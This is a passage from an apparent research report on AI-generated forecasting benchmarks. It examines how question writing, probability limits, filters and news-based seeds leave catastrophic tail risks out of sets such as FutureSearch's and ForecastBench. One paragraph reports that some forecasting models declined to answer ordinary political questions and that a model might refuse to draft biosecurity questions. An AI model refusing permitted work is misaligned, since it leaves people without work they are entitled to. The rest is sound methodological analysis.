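Adler concludes that the leading systems have "a very long way to go". The article describes typical faults but doesn't count the good and bad questions, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The test also had no blind comparison, so Adler knew a chatbot had written each question.

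Good Judgment has a stake in the result. Adler writes forecasting questions for a living and admits to being "not indifferent" to whether a model takes over the job. More recently, the company has also gained a reason to want models to do well. Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Good Judgment is building its own AI tools for generating questions. Hatch also complains that no leaderboard measures the quality of questions, which is a fair point despite the company's stake.

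Adler judged a chatbot's output after one prompt, while the FutureSearch figures describe the small share of drafts that survived research, rewriting and filtering. This difference helps reconcile the two sets of results. Unfiltered drafts also did badly in the OpenForesight training experiment. But some of the faults Adler found can get past the filters. The two questions in the expert's sample whose sources never published the data have the same flaw as Gemini's questions about casualties.

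More importantly, the two tests measure different things. Suppose a chatbot writes a question about whether the UN Security Council will order Russia to withdraw from Ukraine by the end of the year. The question has a clear source and deadline, and it will resolve No without dispute. It would count as a success if judged by annulment rate, but Adler would reject it because everyone knows Russia will veto the order. FutureSearch's questions about slow institutions have a milder version of this problem.

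A better test would have forecasters rate a mix of questions from a filtered system and from Good Judgment's writers, without knowing the source of each. Nobody appears to have published such a test, or to have repeated Adler's with the models of 2026. Adler expected at least one of the four model lines to improve, so the specific faults may well be out of date.

### What automatic resolvers get wrong

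The agents that look up answers have trouble with two kinds of question. One kind requires searching a database. One example is whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its main list, under either of two executive orders, between October 15 and December 31, 2025. A person can settle this by searching the office's records, but most agents can't reliably fill in a search form, click to load more of a page, or pull a particular number out of a long PDF. They can usually find the answer anyway because somebody else has reported it. In this case, the Gemini 3 Pro agents resolved the question incorrectly because they found no news reports of such additions and took that to mean there were none.

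The other kind needs proof that something did not happen. This is easy if the event would have been widely reported. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would know, so a quick search that finds nothing is good evidence for No. But one generated question was whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing or publish a tender for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman cable by the end of 2025. That could happen without any news coverage. To answer No with confidence, an agent would have to find the right official pages and check that the announcement isn't there.

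A large catastrophe would therefore be one of the easiest events to resolve. Its early signs could be much harder, because a missed inspection or an unfiled accident report is more like the cable example than the Greenland one.

Some models handle these cases better than others. One question was whether the US transport department would list any new road safety grants on its website within a certain period. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.5 either recognised that it couldn't verify this or found copies of the page from the right dates in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Gemini 3 Pro looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date within the period, and resolved the question on that basis.

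Using several agents helps only when they make different mistakes. Two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with a third agent that had a different prompt on about 100. Changing the prompt made the third agent a more independent check. When all three made the same mistake, the question never reached Opus 4.5, so the wrong answer was not corrected.

Prediction markets have run into similar problems, with money at stake. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an experiment by Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o resolved 1,660 Polymarket markets and got 89.3% of them right, including 99.7% of those on sports. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that its accuracy on politics and cryptocurrency was only 84–85%. UMA, which settles many of Polymarket's markets, relies on people to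 propose answers, and those answers are right 98.2% of the time.

UMA has also tested its own bot, but its accuracy is unclear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports 75% and attributes many of the errors to answering before the deadline, while *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* gives about 90%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and FutureSearch's newer agents were right about 95% of the time on a set with few sports questions. The gap between sports and politics probably reflects the sources more than the model. Few governments publish results the way a football league does, on the same day, in one place and in a standard form.

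### The questions nobody wrote

Most of these tests check whether a finished question has an answer, whether the answer is right, or whether a forecaster likes the question. Only one examines the set as a whole. The team used software to group the questions into 12 topics, drew 15 random pairs from each topic, and had GPT-5.2 rate how similar the two questions in each pair were. Of the 180 pairs, 126 had nothing in common, 50 overlapped somewhat, 4 were quite similar, and none were duplicates.

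This check is weaker than it seems for large topics. The largest has 337 questions, which form 56,616 possible pairs. Even if nearly every question had one exact duplicate, 15 random pairs would include no duplicates about 96% of the time. The check works better for small topics such as the COP30 climate summit, which had 29 questions.

Even a perfect version of this test would only find questions that appear too often. Finding the missing ones would require a list of what the set should contain, and none of these tests starts with one. As evidence that its questions matter, the team offers its list of topics, which includes international security, economic policy and law. But a topic label doesn't show how much a question matters, since "international security" covers a question about how many F-16s will arrive in Bulgaria as well as one about a nuclear attack. The team says a good question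 set should be representative of real forecasting tasks, and treats usefulness for decisions as secondary. It suggests biosecurity, AI development and geopolitical stability as subjects for future question sets.

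## At which steps do rare catastrophes drop out?

Will a deliberately engineered pathogen kill at least a million people between October 15 and December 31, 2025? This invented question is about a tail risk, and it would probably never reach the finished set from FutureSearch's system. It has no obvious seed, the event's probability is far below the range specified in the prompts, and at least two of the three filters could reject it. A system that writes questions after outcomes are known would also leave it out, because the event didn't happen.

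Bosse and colleagues printed in full the prompts they gave the models. They report how many drafts survived, but not how many each filter rejected or what the rejected drafts were about. Any claim about how a single instruction affected questions about catastrophes is therefore an inference from its wording.

### The news has to mention it first

Most of FutureSearch's seeds were news articles about events of the previous two weeks. A danger that lasts for decades may not be in the news during those two weeks, and if no article mentions it, it supplies no seed.

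The drafting prompt leaves some room for rare catastrophes because it encourages research beyond the article. An agent that reads about a hospital closure could in principle ask about a pandemic, but asking what happens next in the story is more natural. Given an article about a proposed rule on screening orders for synthetic DNA, an agent would probably ask whether the government will publish the rule by December, rather than what somebody might do with the DNA. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news seeds favour current affairs over science and technology, the category an engineered pathogen belongs to until somebody releases it.

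The articles also come too late. Once an outbreak has started, a language model can generate questions about its spread from hundreds of articles, but by then a pandemic may no longer be improbable.

A newer system has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues use agents to look through calendars for scheduled releases, such as company earnings, central bank decisions and official statistics. The agents also search news, event calendars and Polymarket for pending one-off events, such as elections, drug approvals and product launches. In both cases the system keeps the events that many people follow. Pandemics are not scheduled, so they would most likely enter the system through Polymarket, which also lists unscheduled events such as an invasion of Taiwan.

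A question writer can work without news stories. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* started from topic tags, such as "Brazil" or "NBA", and produced 1,000 questions that resolve in 2028 or earlier. A tag such as "biosecurity" would be enough to get a question about pandemics. Hillebrandt's seeds included an interview about biological weapons. Missing seeds are therefore the easiest part of the problem to fix, since it only requires choosing seeds on the missing topics.

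Even with a suitable seed, the agent might not write the question. FutureSearch's prompt allows it to return no drafts, and a model might refuse to write about the subject. When Wang and colleagues tested forecasting agents, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some questions, mostly about politics. But that test didn't involve writing questions about biological weapons, and Hillebrandt's system produced some questions on biosecurity, so refusal is only a possibility.

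### A floor of 5%

Suppose the seeds do include a report on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and the agent thinks of the engineered pandemic. According to the drafting prompt, a good forecast should be between 5% and 95%. The rewriting prompt repeats this range and adds that the forecast should ideally be between 30% and 70%, and that the tournament focuses mostly on things that "can realistically and plausibly happen".

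No base rate exists for an engineered pandemic of this size, because nobody has recorded one. Samotsvety's 22% forecast for a natural pandemic on that scale within ten years gives a rough comparison. If that risk is spread evenly, the chance depends on the window as follows:

| Window | Chance of such a pandemic |
|---|---|
| October 15 to December 31 (78 days) | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 2.5% |
| About 2 years | 5%, the lowest the prompts allow |
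| 10 years | 22% |
| About 14 years | 30%, the bottom of the ideal range |

So even the more familiar kind of pandemic is about ten times too unlikely for the window. The agent can't extend the window because every question must resolve by the end of December.

The rewriting agent can change the threshold, though, and its instructions are to aim for "the number with the highest uncertainty". For a quantity such as deaths from a disease, that number is the median forecast, which the true figure is as likely to exceed as not. The ideal range allows thresholds between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the forecast, and the 5% floor rules out anything beyond the 95th, where catastrophic death tolls usually lie. If the agent follows its instructions, a question about whether a disease will kill a million people becomes one about whether this year will be slightly worse than expected. For example,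 one of the finished questions asks whether the United States would report at least 2,000 measles cases in 2025, and an agent that follows these rules wouldn't ask about 200,000.

Lowering the threshold would hardly help with the engineered pathogen, because even a single death from one within 78 days is presumably less than 5% likely. The agent would have to change the subject, perhaps to new safety rules for laboratories, which the prompt permits.

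As an example of a question to avoid, the prompt gives whether a magnitude-7 earthquake will happen before the end of the year, because a forecaster "can't do much better than just looking at base rates". The objection is to unpredictability rather than rarity, since more than ten earthquakes of that size happen worldwide in a typical year. It also applies to rare natural disasters that nobody can predict, such as a huge volcanic eruption. It applies less to an engineered pandemic, where research into laboratories, terrorist groups and regulation might change a forecast.

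The agents didn't follow this advice strictly. One finished question was whether the US space weather centre would record at least three X-class solar flares, the strongest kind, between October 15 and December 31, though more research wouldn't help much in predicting that either.

The prompts don't steer agents away from grim subjects. One of their examples is a war between China and Taiwan. But the suggested substitute, more than ten missiles within 24 hours, covers anything from a brief exchange of fire to a war that kills millions. A similar substitute for the pandemic might be a single confirmed infection with an engineered virus.

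The probability limits are deliberate. Bosse and colleagues list a "non-extreme base rate" among the main qualities they wanted in a question, partly because questions about improbable events are little help in identifying who forecasts well. The prompts don't make an exception for improbable events that would do great harm.

### What the filters reject

If the agent ignores the limits and passes on the original question, the quality filter then checks for "high entropy", meaning that the answer must not be almost certain. It also checks for room for disagreement, such as two good forecasters differing by at least 20 percentage points without either being clearly wrong. Both writing prompts include the same test.

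This test is stricter than the 5% floor. Two forecasts can be 20 points apart only if one of them is at least 20%. A question that every good forecaster would put at 8% is within the permitted range but fails the disagreement test.

Experts disagree about tail risks, but a short forecast window makes the disagreement look small. Samotsvety's forecasts for a million deaths from AI in a single year within the decade ranged from 1% to 40%, a gap easily wide enough to pass the filter. If those risks are spread evenly over the decade, the forecasts for a 78-day window are about 0.02% and 1.1%. The higher forecast is still roughly 50 times the lower one, but they differ by only about one percentage point, which the filter treats as near agreement.

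The quality filter is more lenient in one respect. It requires that forecasters should expect to learn something before the question resolves, but under its prompt, "nothing happened" counts as learning something. A question about a catastrophe therefore doesn't fail just because the catastrophe probably won't happen before the question resolves.

The ambiguity filter would flag the words "deliberately engineered", since people still argue about the origin of COVID-19. The question may pass the resolvability filter more easily, since a catastrophe on this scale would be impossible to miss. But that filter's checklist includes whether a person could settle the question within ten minutes, and an official death count or a finding about the pathogen's origin might not be ready by December 31.

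Another version of the question could pass both of these filters: "Will the World Health Organization declare an international emergency over a new pathogen by December 31?" A single announcement would settle it. But this version leaves out who made the pathogen, and the organisation could declare an emergency long before a million people had died. A declaration might also be too improbable for the question to pass the quality filter.

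The drafting prompt asks for questions that are diverse and as independent of each other as possible. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it discourages an agent from asking about the same pandemic at a thousand, a million and a hundred million deaths. It takes more than one such question to measure how the probability falls as the severity rises.

### The filter that was never used

Bosse and colleagues originally planned to use their fourth agent's quick forecasts to discard every question below 2% or above 98% as trivial. They kept these questions in the end because there were so few of them. (They don't give the number.)

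At least two things could explain why so few questions had extreme forecasts. The obvious one is that the prompts had already discouraged agents from writing such questions. The other is that some questions were about extremely improbable events, but the forecasting agent gave those events too high a probability.

Simulations suggest that the second explanation is plausible. In the real world an event happens or it doesn't, so nobody can observe that its true probability was 1%. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using computer games. They ran an open-source version of *SimCity*, in which cities grow and sometimes suffer disasters, with nobody playing. They paused 15 cities at two dates each and wrote a report on the city's state at each pause. Then they replayed the game 1,000 times from each pause. If a disaster struck in 15 of the 1,000 replays,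 its probability was about 1.5%.

24 language models read the reports and made forecasts. On the 940 questions with a true probability of 5% or less, every model overestimated on average. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Results were similar in a strategy game, where average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% for events that had a 2% chance. In the city game, more capable models overestimated by less.

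This is partly a result of how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. If an event has a 1.5% chance, a forecast can be at most 1.5 points too low but more than 98 points too high, so even random errors push the average up. Whatever the cause, a model that gives such events an average of 5% or more will let many of them past a 2% cut-off.

It is unclear how far this applies to FutureSearch's agent, because the agent could search the web, while the models in the simulations had only a written report and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning setting. But FutureSearch's results may show the same problem. The five models that forecast the full set gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, and only 29% of the questions resolved Yes.

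A forecasting model is therefore an unreliable way to enforce a probability limit, and its mistakes probably let some questions about tail risks through. The agents that write the questions could also misjudge probabilities, so an agent that aims for at least 5% may sometimes write a question about an event with a 1% chance.

### Catastrophes that didn't happen

Back-generated sets miss the engineered pandemic for a different reason. OpenForesight's prompt requires that the article state the answer word for word and that the answer describe something that has already happened or is happening now. Newspapers don't report that nobody released an engineered virus last month, so no article leads to a question about whether someone would. If the pandemic had happened, thousands of articles would have led to questions about it.

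*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a general bias in questions made from news. A newspaper may report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but it is much less likely to report that schools in Washington are staying open. Yes-or-no questions written from such reports are therefore skewed towards Yes answers. The bias is extreme for catastrophes, because the question set can include those that happened but will rarely include those that could have happened and didn't. A model trained on these questions could learn to predict that any disaster it is asked about will happen.

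The bias can also hide failures that did happen. If a company shuts down early in the year, newspapers soon stop writing about it, so a system that writes questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about the company's third-quarter revenue. That would have been a reasonable question to ask a forecaster the year before, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Many of the questions are also far too specific. One in Daily Oracle asks whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Another asks whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to include several brands and exactly 133,500 cases. Nobody would have thought to ask either question beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have given each a probability close to zero, but both resolved Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than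 90% of Daily Oracle consists of questions like these, although they call this judgment subjective.

Daily Oracle contains many improbable events, but the writer already knew the outcomes when choosing them, so they can't be used to estimate how often improbable events happen.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether a model could answer such questions without forecasting anything. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the earlier questions in a set and tested it on later ones. They gave it no news articles, and its original training predated the events in the questions, so any success above chance had to come mostly from patterns in the questions.

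The paper describes its main result in two ways. In the main text, the classifier got more than 80% of Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions right. In the appendix, which explains the experiment, it got up to 80% of the questions with four possible answers right. Both could be true, but the second would be more remarkable, because guessing gets only 25% of those right.

| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy of the small classifier |
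|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, yes or no (main text) | 50% | Over 80% |
| Daily Oracle, four answers (appendix) | 25% | Up to 80% |
| Remake of Daily Oracle, four answers | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% |

For the remake, the researchers used a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, and better prompts. This reduced the problem, but the classifier was still right more than twice as often as chance. On questions people had written for Metaculus and Manifold, it did only slightly better than chance.

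Because the researchers balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always answering Yes would score 50%, the classifier must have found other clues in the wording. The test therefore doesn't measure the lean towards Yes directly, but it does show that a model can do well on such a set while learning little about the future.

### Three attempts at a repair

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tried to correct the lean towards Yes by having a language model change the main names in a question but keep its theme. A question about schools closing in Nevada could produce one about schools in Washington. A model with web search then looked up the answer to each question. This method adds events that didn't happen, but only ones similar to events that did. It can use an outbreak in one country to write a question about an outbreak in another, but it can't produce questions about a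 kind of disaster that has never happened. Paleka and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, call the method a partial fix and find that the questions are still too specific.

A benchmark can also reuse questions that people asked before the outcome was known, but this creates a problem when deadlines are distant. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether an engineered pandemic would happen before 2036. A benchmark made now could include that question only if the pandemic had already happened, because otherwise the question would still be open. A forecaster who knew how the benchmark was made could therefore deduce that the answer was Yes.

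Paleka and colleagues found a real example in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. That is the right rule for a fair test, but it excludes every question with a distant deadline, and a catastrophe needs a distant deadline for its probability to rise above a few percent.

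Wang and colleagues offer the most promising fix. Their agents choose events for a past date from news and calendars published before that date, then look up the outcomes, so the set can include events that were pending but never happened. In their first release, though, the agents could see the outcomes when writing some of the questions. If newspapers in June had warned of a possible pandemic that never came, this method could produce the question that OpenForesight can't. Without such a warning, the agents would have no seed for it.

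### Death tolls disappear with the numbers

OpenForesight's rule against numerical answers also excludes death tolls, case counts, earthquake magnitudes and financial losses, though it wasn't aimed at disasters. About 65% of the remaining answers are places or people's names.

If an engineered pandemic broke out, OpenForesight could include questions about which country would report the first case or who would lead the investigation, but not about how many people would die. "Turkey" could be the right answer whether the virus infected five people there or five million.

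A question could still specify severity in its wording instead of its answer. For example, the answer to "Which country will be the first to report 10,000 deaths from the virus?" is a country, and the question itself sets the death threshold. The rules allow such questions, but the prompts don't include instructions to write them.

Other researchers reused this method for *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to test AI agents. It also filters out certain types of answer. More than 10,000 articles yielded 330 questions, or about 3 per 100 articles.

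By contrast, OpenForesight's instructions about impact should favour a question about an epidemic over one about a hospital's new director. The drafting prompt calls for high-impact questions, and if several questions from the same article pass the checks, the model has to choose the one with the highest impact, meaning the one relevant to the most people. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that human reviewers of the test set were also told to reject anything too local, such as a minor policy that affects one village. But the model compares at most three questions from one article, so it can't choose a danger that the article never mentions. The researchers acknowledge that relying on news alone biases the set.

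### Some improbable questions got through

FutureSearch's set contains some improbable events, though it would contain hardly any if the prompts and filters worked exactly as written. Examples are the question about Iran leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and one about whether a NATO country would shoot down a crewed Russian military aircraft that had entered its airspace. Both had a window of 78 days. Bosse and colleagues don't print forecasts for either question, but a careful forecaster might well have given each event less than a 5% chance.

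Both subjects were evidently in the news, since other questions in the set ask about the UN sanctions that had just returned on Iran and about Russian drones over NATO territory. An agent reading about drones could easily go on to write a question about a crewed aircraft. The engineered pandemic is much less closely related to anything in a typical fortnight's news.

The two questions also show that the 5% floor is only an instruction, which an agent can break by misjudging the probability. The only filter that would have checked a number was never turned on. The quality filter must have rated both questions "great", so it either found room for disagreement or didn't apply that test strictly.

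The questions about Iran leaving a treaty and an aircraft being shot down are precursor questions, meaning that the answer should change a forecaster's estimate of something much worse, in this case nuclear proliferation or a war between NATO and Russia. Iran's withdrawal would itself kill nobody, and shooting down an aircraft might kill its crew. The process let these questions through, but a question about the disaster itself would have been harder to get through. A similar precursor question for the pandemic might be whether a government would report a theft from a high-security laboratory. That question would need a recent story about such a laboratory and an agent that estimated the chance at 5% or more.

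Templates can reach improbable events more directly, because no model screens each question for interest. Paleka and colleagues quote a ForecastBench template for questions about whether a given type of conflict event in a given country will occur more than ten times as often over 30 days as it has recently. A program can fill this in for every country in the database, including those where nobody expects trouble. It couldn't do the same for engineered pandemics, because no table of past ones exists.

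The direct test for FutureSearch's system would be to rerun the same 2,500 seeds without the probability limits and compare how many questions about catastrophes each run produces. If the counts were similar, the seeds would be the main obstacle. Bosse and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

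## What do existing question sets ask about?

FutureSearch's questions are mostly about what governments, courts and regulators will do next. In a hand count of the 60 FutureSearch questions that Bosse and colleagues print, several were about steps towards a catastrophe and none were about a catastrophe itself. Other question sets have different gaps. Half of ForecastBench's 2024 question bank was about counts of conflict events, and half of the questions it took from Polymarket were about sport.

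### Twelve topics from one autumn

Bosse and colleagues used software to divide the 1,499 questions into 12 groups by meaning, and GPT-5.2 then named each group.

| Topic | Questions | Share | One of the printed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 337 | 22.5% | US approval of a drug for dry eyes |
| US government and public policy | 189 | 12.6% | A government shutdown of at least five days |
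| Macroeconomics and markets | 176 | 11.7% | Electric cars' share of Italian registrations |
| International security and diplomacy | 168 | 11.2% | A Russian drone or missile over Poland or Romania |
| Court cases and investigations | 150 | 10.0% | A new indictment of James Comey |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 121 | 8.1% | New Zealand's recognition of Palestine |
| Sports and politics forecasts | 97 | 6.5% | The Toronto Maple Leafs leading their division |
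| Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 84 | 5.6% | At least 15 named storms |
| Iran nuclear program oversight | 61 | 4.1% | Inspectors' access to Fordow or Natanz |
| Commercial space launches and regulation | 58 | 3.9% | A second flight of the New Glenn rocket |
| COP30 climate negotiations | 29 | 1.9% | The start date of the closing session |
| Elections and vote outcomes | 29 | 1.9% | Who is chief minister of Bihar on December 31 |

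The list closely matches the news at the end of September 2025. Gaza, Iran and COP30 account for 211 questions. All five printed election questions are about the Indian states of Bihar and Kerala, which both held elections before the end of the year.

AI and biosecurity don't appear in the list, and Bosse and colleagues name both as areas for future work. They attribute the lack of science and technology questions to the news seeds. The set could still include a few questions about AI or dangerous pathogens, because the software had to assign every question to a group. It put measles cases and Guatemala's homicide count under "US government and public policy", and limits on Boeing 737 MAX production under "Commercial space launches". There probably weren't many questions about AI or pathogens, since 29 questions about COP30 were enough to form a group.

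Of the 1,499 questions, 436 (29.1%) resolved Yes and 1,058 resolved No. Liptay and colleagues found almost the same mix of topics in the 1,417 questions they kept. FutureSearch reports that 27.3% of those 1,417 resolved Yes.

We can learn very little about tail risks from this share. A set of 100 questions would have about 29 Yes answers if each had a 29% chance of Yes, or if 29 were nearly certain and 71 nearly impossible. FutureSearch's set is probably closer to the first case, because many of its best agent's forecasts fell between 20% and 40%. The published data include that agent's forecast for every question, so anyone could count the forecasts below 5% and read what those questions were about.

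FutureSearch has since built a larger set, Bench to the Future 3, with 2,386 questions asked in late April and May 2026. Its leaderboard page lists scores but not topics. In a change that could matter for tail risks, 371 of the questions ask for a number instead of a yes or no. To answer a numeric question about deaths in an outbreak, a forecaster has to say how likely very high figures are, whereas a yes-or-no question covers only one threshold.

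### A hurricane question without a disaster

Bosse and colleagues print five of the 84 questions on "Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather", a topic where one might expect to find disasters. One asks whether the official summary will list at least 15 named storms, and another whether at least four hurricanes will reach category 3. A third is about the season's accumulated cyclone energy, which combines the strength of the storms with how long they last. The fourth asks whether the US weather agency will describe the season as above normal, and the fifth is the question about solar flares.

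None of the five questions mentions deaths, damage or even a storm reaching land. All four hurricane questions could resolve Yes in a busy season when every storm stayed out at sea, or No in a quiet season when one hurricane hit a large city and killed thousands of people.

A question's resolution criteria are the only reliable guide to how severe an event it asks about. Topic labels don't show severity, and titles can mislead. Many questions cover a range of outcomes, from mild to terrible, and resolve Yes on the mildest one that meets the criteria. FutureSearch reports that forecasting agents sometimes imagine the dramatic version, decide it is unlikely, and forget that a much smaller event would be enough. Somebody who judges a question set by its titles could make the same mistake and think it covers a war when one missile would be enough for a question to resolve Yes.

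### Sixty questions, sorted by harm

The appendix to Bosse and colleagues' paper prints five questions from each topic. The following rule sorts them by harm:

- A question is about mass harm if one of its answers would mean that a single war, epidemic, disaster or attack had killed at least 1,000 people, or had done comparable damage, such as cutting off a country's power or food for weeks.
- A question is about a step towards mass harm if it isn't in the first group, but its answer should noticeably change a forecaster's estimate of the chance of such an event.
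- All other questions go into a third group.

The threshold of 1,000 deaths is deliberately low, to make it easier for the question set to score well. Samotsvety used a threshold of one million deaths.

| Group | Clear cases only | Counting doubtful cases as steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | 0 | 0 |
| Step towards mass harm | 7 | 11 |
| Neither | 53 | 49 |

The seven clear steps all concern either a war between NATO and Russia or an Iranian nuclear weapon. Three ask whether Russian drones or missiles will enter Polish or Romanian airspace, whether a NATO country will shoot down a Russian drone, and whether one will shoot down a crewed aircraft. The other four ask about Iran leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a new tunnel entrance at an underground site near Natanz, inspectors' access to two enrichment plants, and whether the UN's nuclear agency will say it can again keep track of Iran's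 highly enriched uranium.

Four more questions are doubtful. One is whether Russia or China will declare that they won't apply the UN's renewed sanctions on Iran, which affects the nuclear danger less directly. The question about 2,000 measles cases concerns an epidemic, but one that was very unlikely to kill 1,000 Americans. The other two are whether Gaza hostages will be released under a negotiated deal and how many aid trucks will enter Gaza. Both concern a war that had already killed far more than 1,000 people, so they are about whether an existing disaster will get worse, not about a tail risk.

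The question about Guatemala's homicide count comes closest to the first group because it is about deaths. But those deaths come from many separate crimes, and the question is only whether the total will be higher than the year before. Another person using the same rule would probably move a few questions between the second and third groups, but it is hard to see how any of the 60 could move into the first. None of them is about AI, a laboratory or an engineered pathogen.

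These numbers come from the printed examples and may not match the full set. Bosse and colleagues chose the examples to show how varied each topic is, and they may have left out unusual questions or picked striking ones. They also printed five examples per topic regardless of how many questions the topic has, so Iran makes up 8% of the examples but only 4% of the set. Weighting each topic by its size lowers the share of clear steps from 12% to 10%.

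Even if a random sample of 60 contained no questions about mass harm, the full set could still contain dozens. If 5% of the set, or about 75 questions, were about mass harm, about one in 20 random samples of 60 would include none of them. A much better audit is possible, because FutureSearch has published the 1,417 questions, with their full resolution criteria, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. A few people could apply the same rule to all of them in about a week.

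### Half of ForecastBench is conflict counts

After filtering, the 2024 question bank in *ForecastBench* held 6,402 questions, and 3,353 of them (52%) were about security and defence. Of those, 3,220 came from a single source, ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a project that records battles, riots, protests and other political violence around the world. Without the ACLED questions, security and defence makes up only 4% of the bank.

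The health questions have a similar problem. The bank listed 297 questions under "Healthcare & Biology", and 215 of them came from Wikipedia. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* examines 400 questions from the October and November 2025 rounds, including 20 based on Wikipedia's list of infectious diseases. All 20 ask whether somebody will develop a vaccine for a particular disease within the next one to three months, and all resolved No. Most of the 215 are probably similar questions, about events that are improbable but would do a lot of good.

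Each test round draws equally from the nine sources, so models don't have to answer thousands of ACLED questions. In the 2025 sample, 40 of the 400 questions came from ACLED. Half of them asked whether a type of event would increase at all in some country, and 5 of those 20 counted as Yes. The other half used the tenfold template. For example, one asked whether Finland's fatalities in the 30 days before a given date would be more than ten times "one plus" its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. None of these 20 resolved Yes on any date.

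This is a rare-event question by design. If a country has had an average of *a* deaths per 30 days, the question resolves Yes only if deaths in the final 30 days exceed

10 × (1 + *a*).

The "one plus" prevents a single death from resolving the question Yes in a country with no recent deaths. If Finland's average is zero, a Yes requires at least 11 deaths. In a country at war that averages 1,000 deaths a month, a Yes requires more than 10,010, so the question would resolve No even if deaths rose to 9,000 a month.

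The template therefore measures how surprising a change is, not how much harm it does. It would include a sudden war in a peaceful country, but it would also include a bus bombing there and could miss a severe escalation elsewhere. Many of the questions don't involve deaths, since one of the six event types in the sample is protests, and a tenfold rise in protests might be good news.

The tenfold question is also limited by its time window, which is always the 30 days before the chosen date. ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead on questions built from datasets, but a later date doesn't lengthen this window. A war that broke out and ended in 2030 wouldn't affect the answer for 2035.

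ForecastBench's quality filter isn't designed to exclude catastrophes. ForecastBench prompts GPT-4o mini to reject questions that are badly defined, too personal or of no public interest, and to keep a question when in doubt. The prompt's examples of acceptable questions include whether a tsunami will kill at least 50,000 people before 2030. The filter only reduced the bank from 6,435 questions to 6,402. If ForecastBench has few questions about mass deaths, the main reason is that its sources have few.

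### How the benchmark has changed, and what critics miss in it

The 2024 proportions may no longer hold, because the researchers wrote then that they were adding more questions from datasets to even out the categories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still describes the same two types of question: "market" questions from sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and "dataset" questions from databases such as ACLED, the economic database FRED and Yahoo! Finance. One source of human-written questions, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has closed and left only an archive. It supplied just 19 questions in the 2024 table, but they covered unusually serious subjects.

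Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that ForecastBench is far from what decision-makers need. Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, for which models have plenty of historical data. Some market questions, such as those about casualties in a continuing war or the price of a commodity on a given day, are much like dataset questions in practice. Most questions resolved so far are short-term dataset questions. Good Judgment says its clients ask more about new political situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data.

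Good Judgment has a stake here too, but the point about resolved questions is correct and matters for tail risks. A benchmark can include a question about a disaster before 2035, but for years forecasts on it can only be scored against other forecasters' estimates. ForecastBench, for example, scores forecasts on market questions that are still open against the latest crowd estimate.

The critique doesn't specifically discuss catastrophes. A benchmark could include new political situations and clients' own questions, as Good Judgment wants, and still leave out pandemics.

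### What people choose to ask

Because ForecastBench sorts questions from different platforms into the same categories, it also shows what people ask about when they write the questions themselves.

| Subject | Metaculus (722 questions) | Polymarket (914) | Manifold (372) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2% | 51% | 17% |
| Politics and governance | 18% | 21% | 4% |
| Economics and business | 8% | 17% | 3% |
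| Science and technology | 24% | 2% | 18% |
| Security and defence | 15% | 1% | 2% |
| Healthcare and biology | 10% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Everything else | 23% | 8% | 52% |

The mix of topics differs widely between sites in the table. Metaculus had 71 questions about health and biology, while Polymarket had 3. *ForecastBench* took only questions with a lot of activity, so the table shows what each site's users cared about in mid-2024 more than the full range of questions on the site. Polymarket, for example, may have offered questions about wars or epidemics that its traders ignored.

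Good Judgment's own public site leans towards business. In spring 2026, Good Judgment Open had 148 questions tagged "Business", 31 tagged "Security and Conflict", 13 tagged "Health" and 5 tagged "Environment". (A question can have several tags.)

RAND's questions were closer to tail risks. One of them, *From 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2023, will ACLED record 10,000* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2023), is about whether battles in Yemen will cause 10,000 or more deaths within a year. That would count as mass harm under the rule above, which none of FutureSearch's 60 examples did. The question uses the same database as the tenfold template but sets a fixed number of deaths, so a Yes means the same amount of harm whatever happened the year before. A program could write the same question for every country in the database.

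In 2026, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a state would use AI in a cyberattack that seriously disrupted critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July, and whether a jihadist group would capture Bamako, the capital of Mali, by June. Both questions resolved No. Someone writing questions about AI from two weeks of news might not think of one like the first.

### Do models add a bias or inherit one?

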